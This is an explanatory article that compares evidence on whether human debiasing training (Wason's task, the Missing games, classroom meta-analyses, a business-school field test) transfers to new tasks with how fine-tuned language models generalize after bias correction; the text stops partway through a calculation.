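# Does the transfer record of human debiasing training predict how bias-corrected language models generalize?

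## What counts as near and far transfer in people and in language models?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard such as logic, probability or the facts. For example, a person might consistently remember the evidence for one side and forget the rest. Occasional mistakes, such as adding up a bill wrongly, don't count. Debiasing training is teaching or practice meant to make a person or model show such a bias less often. Psychologists have tried lectures, videos and computer games, and some of these help people with the kind of problem they practiced. Psychologists still disagree about whether people then reason better about anything else. This is part of a much older disagreement about transfer, which is the carrying-over of any kind of learning beyond the material learned.

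Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also give biased answers in predictable circumstances, for instance by agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Researchers can reduce a particular bias through training, but developers also want to know whether the correction will hold when the wording or subject changes, or after further training. Research on human transfer goes back more than a century and research on corrected models only a few years, so it is natural to use the human findings to forecast how the models will behave. The forecast can only be as good as the match between near and far transfer in people and in models, and even psychologists use "near" and "far" loosely.

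### One bias, several distances

Confirmation bias is a convenient example because researchers have measured it in both people and models. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, define it as the tendency to select, interpret, focus on and remember information in a way that confirms what one already thinks. In the classic laboratory test, from 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. A typical participant guesses "even numbers going up by two", proposes 8, 10, 12, hears that it fits, and grows more confident. The actual rule was any three numbers in ascending order. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in language models, reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule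 right at their first announcement and 21 got it eventually. The measure of bias is the number of triples that contradict the participant's current hypothesis divided by the number that fit it, so a higher ratio means less bias.

*Failing to Falsify* acknowledges that a triple that fits the hypothesis can still refute it, if the true rule is narrower than the hypothesis. Someone who believes the rule is "any ascending numbers" when it is "even numbers going up by two" can propose 1, 5, 9, which fits the belief, and learn that the belief is wrong. A person trained to propose only contradicting triples would therefore score well on the ratio but might sometimes reason worse. This failure is called overcorrection, which means applying a debiasing rule where the original judgment was sound, so that accuracy falls.

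Suppose a course teaches people to propose triples that could disprove their own hypothesis. If they then do better with a new hidden rule, that is near transfer, a gain on tasks that closely resemble the trained ones. Far transfer is a gain on tasks that differ from the trained ones in structure, subject matter or setting. An example would be a physician who took the course, later settles on pneumonia and orders the one test that could rule it out. Retention is how much of the gain remains after time has passed or, for a model, after further training. It also matters whether the test contains a cue, meaning anything that reminds the judge of the training or warns that someone is measuring a bias. A sheet headed "reasoning exercise" and the sight of the same instructor are both cues.

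### From identical elements to nine dimensions

In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued from a series of experiments that practice transfers from one activity to another only where the two share identical elements. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimeters and learned the true area after each guess. They got better at judging rectangles but generally improved less on other shapes, and some people showed no improvement at all on some of those tests. People were also markedly better at judging one size than a neighboring size more often than chance would explain. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that "estimating areas" is a set of small, separate abilities.

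One participant was an exception. This person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and had formed the habit of adding a little to the first impression, which works for triangles as well as rectangles. Thorndike and Woodworth counted the habit as an identical element. It is also a small example of debiasing training that transferred, though a single participant is weak evidence.

The theory's predictions depend on what counts as an element. In the version that the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes, elements were specific facts and skills, so practice in writing letters helps with writing words. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) describes a broader version, in which the shared elements can be processing steps or even patterns of neural activity. The theory predicts less as the definition broadens. Transfer from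 the confirmation-bias course to a hospital should fail if the element is "a triple of numbers", which nothing in a hospital shares, but succeed if it is "look for what would prove you wrong", which nearly every decision shares. Unless someone names the elements before the test, the theory can fit either result.

A century of such experiments did not settle the matter. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed the lack of progress on researchers who used one label for unlike things, and proposed nine dimensions for classifying studies. Three of them concern what the learner transfers. The skill may be a fixed procedure ("propose a triple outside your hypothesis") or a general principle ("look for what would prove you wrong"). The tester may measure speed, accuracy or a change in approach. And the test may make light or heavy demands on memory, because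 carrying out a rule on request is easier than first noticing, without a cue, that the situation calls for it.

The other six dimensions describe how far the new context lies from the old one:

- knowledge domain, as in the step from number puzzles to medicine;
- physical context, such as a clinic instead of a classroom;
- temporal context, from minutes after the training to years;
- functional context, meaning what the task is for (an exam, a job, a game);
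- social context, alone or in a group;
- modality, which takes in the format of the task, for example multiple choice against an essay or a conversation.

A study can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others. If people train on number puzzles and an hour later take a multiple-choice test about medical cases in the same room, the transfer is far in domain but near in place, time and purpose. For this reason, Barnett and Ceci called it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They judged that there was substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but that the critical conditions for many key questions had not been tested. Their scheme has no common unit for comparing dimensions, so it can't show whether a month's delay is "farther" than a change of format.

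Researchers continue to define near and far transfer to suit their fields. *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits* (2024) treats a change in test format as near transfer and reserves "far" for changes such as applying what one has learned to new but conceptually related information. In *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* (2017), near transfer means that the treatment stays the same but the patient's story changes. The National Research Council defines far transfer as transfer from school subjects to settings outside school. *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), on cognitive psychology in education, links near transfer to retention and far transfer to conceptual understanding, a link the definitions above do not make. In *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning*, LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement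 to the word "context", which means the physical surroundings in memory research and the similarity of the materials or mental operations in educational research.

Standards for generalization differ especially widely in debiasing research. Morewedge and colleagues, who tested debiasing games, count it as generalization when people improve on question types that the game left out. Korteling and colleagues accept only changes in behavior measured without warning, in realistic conditions outside the training. The same results can therefore support both "debiasing generalizes" and "there is almost no evidence that debiasing transfers".

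### How a model learns, and what a held-out test holds out

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, to produce a general-purpose "base model". Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones.

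Prompting does not change a model's weights. The user adds instructions or examples to the model's input, such as "before you answer, list the evidence against your first guess", and their effect ends when they are removed. A debiasing prompt is therefore more like a reminder than a course, and it counts as a cue in the sense used above. Only fine-tuning is a reasonable counterpart to human training.

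Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give a clear example of the fine-tuning kind. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, plain questions and kept its step-by-step reasoning. Then they added to each question a remark in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tuned the model to produce its original reasoning despite the remark. They did not need to know which answers were correct, because they were training the model to match the reasoning it had given without the remark.

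To find out what such training has achieved, researchers test on biases, formats or domains that they held out of the training. The weakest and most traditional held-out test keeps out only individual items. Researchers shuffle one collection of questions, train on part of it and test on the rest. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on how language systems generalize. They explain that this random split fell out of favor because systems with excellent scores often turned out to rely on shortcuts. For example, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another can get many cases right from the second sentence alone, because a word such as "not" tends to go with the answer "contradiction". The shortcut works within the same collection but fails elsewhere. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish six kinds of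 generalization that researchers test, including generalization to other tasks, languages and domains. They report no real agreement on which kinds matter, a disagreement similar to the one over near and far transfer in people.

Chua and colleagues trained on one bias with three sets of questions, then tested on four other sets and on eight other biases. A new bias has no obvious place among the nine dimensions. The human counterpart would be a course on confirmation bias followed by a test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant first number on later estimates. Whether that counts as near or far transfer presumably depends on what the two biases have in common, which is the identical-elements problem again.

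### Matching the distances

*Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) proposes applying Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy to AI systems and measuring, among other things, how steeply performance drops as transfer distance grows. The proposal is theoretical, and it does not work for every kind of distance, because some kinds do not exist for both people and AI systems.

| Distance | A person trained against confirmation bias | Nearest test of a corrected model | Quality of the match |
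|---|---|---|---|
| New items | Looks for a new hidden number rule | Fresh questions of the trained type | Close |
| New format | Writes an open case analysis after multiple-choice practice | Open answers instead of multiple choice, or the same bias in other wording | Close |
| New domain | Moves from number puzzles to medical diagnosis | A subject absent from the fine-tuning data | Partial: pre-training has probably covered the subject |
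| New purpose | Moves from an exercise to paid work | Real use instead of a benchmark | Partial |
| Later time | Repeats the test after weeks without practice | The same test after further fine-tuning on other material | None for the passage of time itself |
| No cue | Makes a decision without knowing that anyone is measuring bias | A task with no debiasing instruction and no sign of a test | Partial: hard to verify |
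| New place or company | Decides in a clinic, or in a committee | Other software or other models around the model | None for physical place in a text-only model |

The row for domain obscures a difference in what people and models have already seen. Hupkes and colleagues point out that researchers seldom control, or even know, what the pre-training text contained, so "new" can only mean new relative to the fine-tuning. People also have prior experience, but few have read most published reasoning puzzles. A model has quite possibly seen Wason's task, along with its solution and many explanations of the bias it reveals.

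Time is the clearest mismatch. People forget, and a follow-up after eight weeks measures how much. A model's stored weights are the same after eight weeks as on the first day, so waiting tests nothing. What can erase a correction is more training, and that is a different process from a person's getting on with life for two months. (The phrase "temporal generalisation" in machine learning does not fill the hole: Hupkes and colleagues use it for tests on text from a different period than the training text.)

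A psychologist can limit cues by hiding a test's purpose behind an ordinary assignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related weakness in tests of models, which it calls the "evaluation gap". Results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. For example, a multiple-choice question with a planted hint is very different from a conversation in which a user gradually reveals an opinion over twenty messages.

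### Measuring a gain and its spread

Studies of people often report a standardized effect size, which puts results from different questionnaires on one scale:

*d* = (mean bias of the untrained group − mean bias of the trained group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals differ. A *d* of 0.5 means that the average trained person is half a standard deviation less biased than the average untrained person. A single model is not a group of individuals. One can calculate its spread over questions or over repeated fine-tuning runs (Chua and colleagues averaged eight), but that spread doesn't measure differences between individuals, so a *d* from people and a *d* from a model are in different units.

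Percentages are easier to compare, provided the reader knows whether they are absolute or relative. An absolute reduction is the drop in percentage points, and a relative reduction is that drop as a share of the starting level. Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed toward it than when the prompt did not. For the trained bias, on new question sets, this rate fell from 23% to 3%, an absolute reduction of 20 points and, by their calculation, a relative reduction of 86%. For the eight untrained biases, the average fell from 43% to 27%, a reduction of 16 points, or 37%. The untrained biases therefore improved almost as much as the trained one in points, but less than half as much in relative terms.

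The transfer ratio condenses the comparison into one figure:

transfer ratio = reduction in bias on untrained tasks ÷ reduction in bias on trained tasks

If a hypothetical course cuts bias from 60% to 20% on trained items and from 60% to 45% on untrained ones, the reductions are 40 and 15 points. The ratio is 15 ÷ 40 = 0.375, so a little over a third of the gain carried over. Relative reductions give the same ratio here because both starting levels are 60%. They give a different ratio when the starting levels differ, as in the figures from Chua and colleagues, which yield 0.80 in points and 0.43 in relative terms. Both calculations are valid, but a ratio is nearly meaningless unless it is reported with its unit.

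Part of a reduction in bias may also come from something other than debiasing. Korteling and colleagues describe a study in which people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later, apparently because they had already taken the test. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model on ordinary questions without biasing remarks, and its rate on the untrained biases still fell from 43% to 38%. Compared with that model, the reductions shrink to 13 percentage points on the trained bias and 11 on the untrained ones.

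The ratio misleads most when the gain on trained items is small. Suppose a second course lowers bias from 60% to 56% on trained items and from 60% to 57% on untrained ones. Its ratio is 0.75, twice that of the first course, even though it reduces bias on untrained items by only 3 points, compared with 15 for the first. Measurement error makes this worse. If each reduction could be off by 3 points either way, the first course's ratio could be between 0.28 and 0.49, while the second's could be between 0 and 6. If training did not reduce bias on the trained items at all, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero.

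## How much do debiasing games and lessons reduce bias, and for how long?

Some of the best-documented large gains on trained tasks come from video games that the US intelligence services paid for. In 2005 a presidential commission found that analysts who believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had tended to discount evidence that it had none. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, later ran a program called Sirius to find out whether games could train such errors away. It chose six biases that it thought affected all kinds of intelligence analysis. Two were confirmation bias and anchoring. The others were:

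- bias blind spot, or seeing oneself as less biased than one's peers;
- fundamental attribution error, or explaining what people do by their character when circumstances explain it better;
- representativeness, or judging how probable something is by how typical it looks;
- social projection, or assuming that other people think and feel as one does oneself.

### What players and viewers did

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two of the games, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* and its sequel, *Missing: The Final Secret*. In the first, the player searches for a neighbor who has disappeared and clears her of a crime. Each of the three levels follows the same steps:

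1. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, and the software scores them for bias. In one scene, according to Tampere University's *How Video Games Help People Make Better Decisions*, Terry mentions her own experience with Facebook apps, and an answer close to hers later counts as biased.
2. Play stops for an "after-action review", in which experts explain each bias and give examples.
3. Players rate how biased they were during the level, which is also how the game elicits bias blind spot. Then they see how biased they actually were.
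4. Players answer practice questions and get immediate feedback. The first game has five of these, all on confirmation bias. In the sequel, players who keep giving biased answers get more questions, up to 16.

Players learn to look for other explanations, to change one factor at a time when testing a cause, and to trust large samples over small ones.

The comparison group watched a 30-minute IARPA video, *Unbiasing Your Biases*, or its sequel. A narrator defines the biases, actors commit them, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid them. Viewers make no decisions and get no feedback. The game takes roughly an hour, so any difference between the two groups could come from the extra time.

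### The two experiments

Morewedge and colleagues recruited volunteers in Pittsburgh and paid them $30 for a laboratory session and $30 for an online follow-up. Participants took a test of three biases, played a game or watched a video by random assignment, and then took a second version of the test. They received a third version by email weeks later. Scores ranged from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (only biased answers).

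Experiment 1 covered bias blind spot, confirmation bias and fundamental attribution error. Of 278 recruits, 243 successfully completed the laboratory session, 160 with the game and 83 with the video, and 196 of them took the follow-up eight weeks later. Experiment 2 covered anchoring, projection and representativeness. Of 269 recruits, 238 completed the session, and 192 of them took the follow-up 12 weeks later. Both experiments lost about a fifth of their participants between the laboratory session and the follow-up. If the people who had learned least were also the most likely to ignore the email, the follow-up results overstate how much the training reduced bias over time.

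In Experiment 1, the games reduced overall bias by 46% immediately and 35% after eight weeks. In Experiment 2, they reduced it by 32% immediately and 24% after 12 weeks. In both experiments, about three-quarters of the immediate reduction remained at follow-up. The videos reduced bias by 19% immediately and 20% at follow-up in Experiment 1, and by 26% and 19% in Experiment 2.

Results for the separate biases varied much more. The effect sizes below differ slightly from the *d* defined earlier, which compared a trained group with an untrained one. Judging by the reported tests, Morewedge and colleagues divided people's average change from the first test to a later one by the standard deviation of those changes.

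| Bias | Game, at once | Game, follow-up | Video, at once | Video, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot (8 weeks) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error (8 weeks) | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias (8 weeks) | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring (12 weeks) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Social projection (12 weeks) | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
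| Representativeness (12 weeks) | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

Players kept nearly all of their improvement on bias blind spot but only about half of it on confirmation bias and social projection. Bias blind spot makes up a third of the overall score in Experiment 1, but people can improve on it without making better decisions. The test asks them to compare their own susceptibility to bias with that of others, so someone who has just learned that most people underrate their own bias can score better by rating themselves as more biased. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that changes in bias blind spot did not correlate with changes in confirmation bias.

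Half of the players in Experiment 1 played only the first of the three levels, and their overall bias fell by about as much as everyone else's. The first level may produce most of the reduction, or the groups may have been too small to show a difference.

### The three kinds of question the game left out

For transfer, the most interesting result is a comparison inside the confirmation-bias test. The test contained six kinds of question, which Morewedge and colleagues call facets, and the game taught only three of them. Players learned to choose questions that test a hunch about someone's personality, and to work out which of several factors caused a result. They did not learn to judge from a set of cases whether two things go together, or to choose between a person with striking good and bad points and a person with few of either. The remaining two facets come from Peter Wason, whose number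 triples appeared earlier and who also devised a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. The game taught one of his tasks and left out the other. (The paper's supplement swaps the dates of the two, so it is hard to be sure which was which.)

Right after the game, the effect was 0.78 on trained facets and 0.79 on untrained ones. Eight weeks later it was 0.24 on trained facets and 0.65 on untrained ones. Put into the formula for the transfer ratio, these give:

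at once: 0.79 ÷ 0.78 = 1.01

after eight weeks: 0.65 ÷ 0.24 = 2.7

The first ratio looks like complete transfer. The second is hard to believe if taken literally, because it would mean that the game worked almost three times as well on questions it had never taught. Its small denominator makes it imprecise. With 130 people at follow-up, an approximate 95% interval around the denominator of 0.24 runs from 0.07 to 0.41, so even if the numerator of 0.65 were exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 9.

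The two ratios also don't measure the relative size of the reductions in bias, because each effect size is divided by its own standard deviation. A direct comparison by Morewedge and colleagues is safer. After adjusting for pretest scores, they found that players did slightly better on trained facets than on untrained ones immediately after the game (*d* = 0.20), with no significant difference eight weeks later. So the gain reached the untrained facets, but there is no good reason to think it was larger there.

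It is less clear why the effect on trained facets shrank so much. One possible reason is that half of the players saw only one level. Each level of the sequel elicits different variants of the biases. If the first game works the same way, some of the "trained" questions were new to many players.

Participants had seen all six kinds of question in the pretest, shortly before playing, so part of their improvement on the untrained facets could come from that earlier exposure. The immediate test took place in the same laboratory as the game, on the same day and with the same purpose. On Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions, the untrained facets differed modestly from the trained ones in format and content, and hardly at all otherwise. Researchers run similar held-out format tests on corrected language models, though a model doesn't normally take a pretest that changes it.

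### Knowing about a bias and avoiding it

Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize biases in short descriptions of someone's behavior, and the video improved recognition more than the game did. In Experiment 1, scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 among viewers and from 36 to 59 among players. In Experiment 2, they rose from 39 to 74 among viewers and from 36 to 63 among players. But in both experiments the game reduced overall bias in people's own answers more than the video did, so anyone comparing the two by recognition scores alone would have chosen the less effective one.

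By the follow-ups, both groups' recognition scores had fallen to about 50, and the viewers no longer had a lead.

Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, replicated the immediate result with the second game and the second video. Viewers again learned to recognize biases better than players did, and players again reduced their own bias more. But within each trained group, the people who improved most at recognition also tended to reduce their bias most (the correlation was 0.26 among players and 0.42 among viewers). Knowledge therefore seems to help somewhat, but even among viewers, gains in recognition account for only about 18% of the variation in bias reduction.

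Morewedge and colleagues thought that training helped players more than viewers because players got personal feedback and practice. Yoon and colleagues added a group whose results cast some doubt on this explanation. Each participant in this group watched another person's game live on their own screen, with sound, but could not communicate with the player. They made no decisions in the game and saw only the player's feedback.

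The observers did nearly as well as the players, except on social projection, where players did clearly better. The effect was 2.00 for playing, 1.86 for observing and 1.52 for the video, measured immediately after training on the same pretest-to-posttest scale as before. Observers reduced their overall bias significantly more than people who watched the video, and the gap between observers and players was not quite significant. Observers' results did not depend on how well the player they watched avoided bias or how much that player improved. Feedback on one's own errors therefore seems less essential than it first appeared, though the game also took longer than the video and used different examples.

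Yoon and colleagues ran two online experiments with a much simpler lesson to separate the effect of watching from that of being told. Participants guessed the weight of a household object such as a teapot, saw another person's guess, and could then revise their own. Averaging the two guesses is usually a good idea, but people do it too rarely. Some participants read an explanation of averaging, some watched a five-minute recording of someone averaging with a calculator, some did both, and some did neither. Watching alone made people average more on a new set of objects, by 0.54 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.82 in the other. Reading and watching together worked better than reading alone. Guessing the weights of new objects is the same type of task, so this is near transfer, but it shows that people can learn a debiasing rule from another person's example without being told the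 rule.

### Retests, shaky scales and generous scoring

Neither experiment in *Debiasing Decisions* had an untrained group. Everyone received the game or the video, so the improvement from the first test to the second includes any gain from having taken a similar test before.

Yoon and colleagues included the missing untrained group for the second set of biases. Of their 277 participants, 74 took a five-minute break between the two tests instead of training. This group's overall bias still fell, with an effect of 0.38. The improvement was confined to representativeness, since practice alone made no reliable difference to anchoring or projection. Every form of training reduced bias much more than the break did, so retesting explains only a small part of the immediate gain. The experiment had no follow-up and did not include confirmation bias.

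The best evidence on later effects comes from *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017), an independent evaluation of several games from the program. (Three of the evaluators had also rechecked the data of Morewedge and colleagues.) The evaluation included the comparison group mentioned earlier, which watched an unrelated video and was still less biased eight weeks later. According to Korteling and colleagues, the people who played the games still did better than this group. The 35% and 24% figures for *Missing* have no such comparison group.

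Measuring anchoring is a separate problem. Psychologists often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who do well on some items also do well on the others. The anchoring scale in Experiment 2 had alphas between 0.52 and 0.62, below the common minimum of 0.7, so Korteling and colleagues call the anchoring results meaningless. This seems too harsh. A noisy scale is poor at identifying which individuals are prone to anchoring, but noise alone would not make a trained group's average improve while an untrained group's stays the same, and Yoon and colleagues found that difference with an equally weak scale. The low alpha does suggest that "anchoring" may be several loosely related tendencies, which makes it harder to say what improved.

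The scoring rules may be a bigger weakness, because they cannot detect overcorrection. Yoon and colleagues describe these rules for anchoring and projection scales that appear to be the same ones Morewedge and colleagues used. In one projection question, participants say whether it is good that Supreme Court justices serve for life, then estimate what percentage of Americans would give the same answer. In polls, 60% said no. A participant who says no and guesses that 92% agree scores 0.2 out of 1 for overestimating agreement. A participant who says no and guesses that 5% agree is further from the truth but gets full marks, because underestimating agreement counts as unbiased. Similarly, an anchoring estimate gets full marks if it overshoots the correct answer on the side away from the anchor.

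In another set of projection questions, people rate themselves on a trait and then rate the average American or another participant. The score improves as the two ratings get further apart, regardless of how large the real difference is. A player who has learned that "other people are less like you than you think" can raise this score by applying the rule to every question.

The reductions in projection, and to some extent in anchoring, are therefore not proof of better judgment. The gains on representativeness, which are the largest, are more convincing because its questions have correct answers in logic or statistics.

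### Other games from the same program

Rhodes and colleagues tested *Missing* and four other games: *MACBETH*, *Heuristica*, *Cycles* and *Enemy of Reason*. They combined the biases into one score and compared the games with a video on the same biases. In the first experiment, with 301 people, all five games and the video reduced bias. Three games reduced it more than the video did immediately after training, and four did after eight weeks. The second experiment, with 325 people, retested the three best games. Two of them reduced bias more than the video did immediately after training, but none did after 12 weeks.

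This fits the results from *Missing* rather well. The game's overall advantage over the video was clear at eight weeks and borderline at 12 (p = 0.057). Morewedge and colleagues tested different biases at the two delays, so the weaker result at 12 weeks could come from a bias on which videos do well, rather than from the game's advantage wearing off in the third month.

In other experiments with these games, playing usually reduced bias, but how the game compared with a video varied. In the review by Korteling and colleagues, neither the game nor the video was consistently better in the first large *MACBETH* study (753 people). The game did better in two later *MACBETH* experiments, and the video did not reduce confirmation bias in the first of them. *Heuristica* reduced all three of its target biases and outperformed its video, with the effect still present eight weeks later.

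Playing a game twice sometimes helped more than playing it once. A second session of *MACBETH* improved the results for confirmation bias but not for fundamental attribution error. In an experiment on another game, a second session made no difference to confirmation bias on the day but helped eight weeks later, so an immediate test can miss some of the benefit of repetition.

*Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction* compared a game and a video that each lasted 30 minutes, and found the game more effective overall. Korteling and colleagues looked at each bias separately and found that the game outperformed the video only on confirmation bias. Neither reduced bias blind spot, although a similar game had done so in an earlier experiment. Extra time may therefore explain some of the advantage that longer games have over videos, but it doesn't seem to explain the advantage on confirmation bias.

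Not every game did this well. In an experiment with 301 people, a game on anchoring and representativeness did no better than a slideshow lecture. The effect of either one alone faded within four weeks, and only the effect of the two combined held up. This is one reason to be cautious about generalizing from one game to others. The results for *Missing* also call for caution because four of the six researchers who tested it in *Debiasing Decisions* had helped make it.

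### Why the classroom average is so much lower

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomized trials of debiasing training with 10,941 students. They combined 160 effects on the likelihood of committing a bias, drawn from 41 of the trials. The average improvement over control conditions was *g* = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. (Hedges' *g* is Cohen's *d* with a small correction for sample size.) An effect of this size means that the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

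Even that may be optimistic, because the reviewers judged every trial to be at unclear or high risk of bias. Bias here means flaws in how a trial was run or reported that could distort its result. The reviewers also saw some risk of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

The overall effect of *Missing* in Experiment 1 was 1.68, more than six times as large. Part of the gap comes from the yardstick. An effect size for change within the same people relates to an ordinary one as follows, if the spread of scores stays the same:

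*d* for change = ordinary *d* ÷ √(2 × (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the correlation between people's first and second scores. Heerma van Voss and colleagues, who used related scales, report correlations of 0.57 for confirmation bias and 0.68 for bias blind spot. Those correlations would reduce the effect size of 1.68 to between about 1.35 and 1.6, so how the effect size is calculated matters but can't explain most of the gap.

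The choice of comparison matters more. The 1.68 compares players with their own earlier scores, while the meta-analysis compares trained students with a control group. *Debiasing Decisions* has no untrained controls, but players' advantage over viewers, adjusted for pretest scores, can be calculated from its reported tests. It was about 1.1 standard deviations immediately and 0.5 after eight weeks in Experiment 1, and 0.5 immediately and 0.3 after 12 weeks in Experiment 2. The 0.3 is close to the classroom average, but the comparison is demanding because the viewers were trained too. Yoon and colleagues found that every kind of training gave an immediate advantage of more than 1.2 over the people who only took a break. Much of the gap with the classroom average therefore remains even with an untrained control group.

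The rest presumably comes from what the studies taught and how they tested it. The meta-analysis covers formal teaching in schools and universities and averages over good and bad lessons. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the project, the reviewers report that games worked better than lectures and that practice with immediate feedback seemed to matter most. Lessons on several biases at once also worked better than lessons on one, as a University of Queensland (2025) press release repeats. *Missing* has all these features.

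The two bodies of evidence also differ on which biases respond to training. The reviewers found confirmation bias "almost impossible to budge", whereas players of *Missing* improved on it by 1.09. The reviewers also list representativeness among the biases that seem hard to overcome, but *Missing* and its video did best on that bias. Better lessons could explain some of this, but differences between the tests are at least as likely an explanation. The second game teaches that large samples are more reliable than small ones, and minutes later participants take a representativeness test that includes questions about large and small samples. A test written by someone else, using problems the lesson wasn't designed around, would probably show a smaller gain.

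More recently, Heerma van Voss and colleagues gave a 15-minute lecture and a group exercise on confirmation bias to master's students and to more than half of the people who had worked on a European country's national risk assessment. Usable data came from 56 analysts and 116 students. Both groups showed less confirmation bias immediately afterwards, on general questions and on questions about national risks. There was no untrained group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A person's confirmation bias on general questions barely predicted their confirmation bias on risk questions (*r* = 0.19). Short, noisy scales lower such a correlation, but one this small leaves room for doubt that the two sets of questions measure a single habit that training could fix once and for all.

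In the study with the longest follow-up, *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) compared 397 students taking either critical thinking or other philosophy classes. The critical thinking students became much less prone to four errors, including the sunk cost fallacy and mistaking correlation for causation. The effect sizes exceeded 0.80, and the effects lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. A larger and longer-lasting effect than the classroom average is plausible, because a term of teaching provides far more training than an hour of play. But if the students chose their own classes, those who signed up for critical thinking may have been readier to learn it.

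## Does training change decisions when nobody is reminded of bias?

Most participants in experiments on debiasing games knew that someone was testing their judgment. They played a game about bias and then answered questions about bias, often in the same room on the same day. One objection to this evidence, which Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) attribute to Daniel Kahneman in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, is that training may teach people to recognize and correct for a bias when something prompts them, but will not change the decisions they make in ordinary life without a reminder.

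The objection is stronger for debiasing than for most other skills. Someone who sees a column of figures knows to add them, but people get no such signal when their judgment is biased, because biases are largely unconscious and, as Korteling and colleagues note, feel natural and self-evident. A manager who has looked only at the good news about a plan doesn't feel that anything is wrong, so nothing prompts them to recall a lesson on confirmation bias. People could therefore know the rule, apply it perfectly in a test and never use it again. Sellier and colleagues also mention a more pessimistic possibility, the Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are being watched. In that case, even gains in the laboratory would not show that anyone had learned much.

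To answer the objection, researchers have to measure a decision that people don't connect with the training. Sellier and colleagues did this with students at HEC Paris, a business school.

### A business case with no mention of bias

The school offered 318 students in three graduate programs a free session with *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the detective game that reduced confirmation bias in the laboratory. It told them that the training could improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and all but two volunteered. Each volunteer chose one of several sessions held over 20 days and played for 80 to 100 minutes, long enough to finish at least two of the three levels.

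In one of their regular classes, the same students individually solved a business case. The case was not on the syllabus, the teachers had not run the game, and nobody mentioned a link between the case and the game. Students who had played the game before the class were the trained group, and the rest were the untrained group. Sellier and colleagues dropped 26 students who weren't certain that the case was new to them, which left 182 trained and 108 untrained. They explained the experiment only after everyone had finished both the game and the case.

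The case was a disguised version of *Carter Racing*, which Brittain and Sitkin wrote in 1988 as a parallel to NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The student leads a car racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Engine failure would be expensive, but withdrawing has a large, certain cost, so racing looks attractive if failure seems unlikely. According to the data, the engine is almost certain to fail at the day's low temperature.

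Students can see the link between cold and engine failure only by comparing two graphs, one showing the temperatures at which engines failed and the other the temperatures of races without a failure. The graphs have different vertical scales, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engines failed at 12, 17 and 24 degrees. Those failures alone show no clear pattern, but if every race without a failure took place above 18 degrees, cold looks dangerous. A student who already favors racing may look only at the failures, find no pattern and stop searching too early, which is a form of confirmation bias.

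The case was quite different from the training in subject and format. The game is about corporate fraud and uses multiple-choice questions and ratings, whereas the case required one decision about a car race and a written justification. The purpose and setting were closer. Both were exercises at the same school, and students who had heard that the game would improve their managerial decisions then had to make one. Nothing specifically reminded them of bias, but the setting may have been a faint general reminder. The "field" in the paper's title is a classroom, where the students' decisions put no real engines or jobs at risk.

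### How large was the difference?

Of the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the untrained students. These figures allow three common comparisons:

difference: 72.2 − 58.8 = 13.4 percentage points

relative reduction: 13.4 ÷ 72.2 = 0.186, or about 19%

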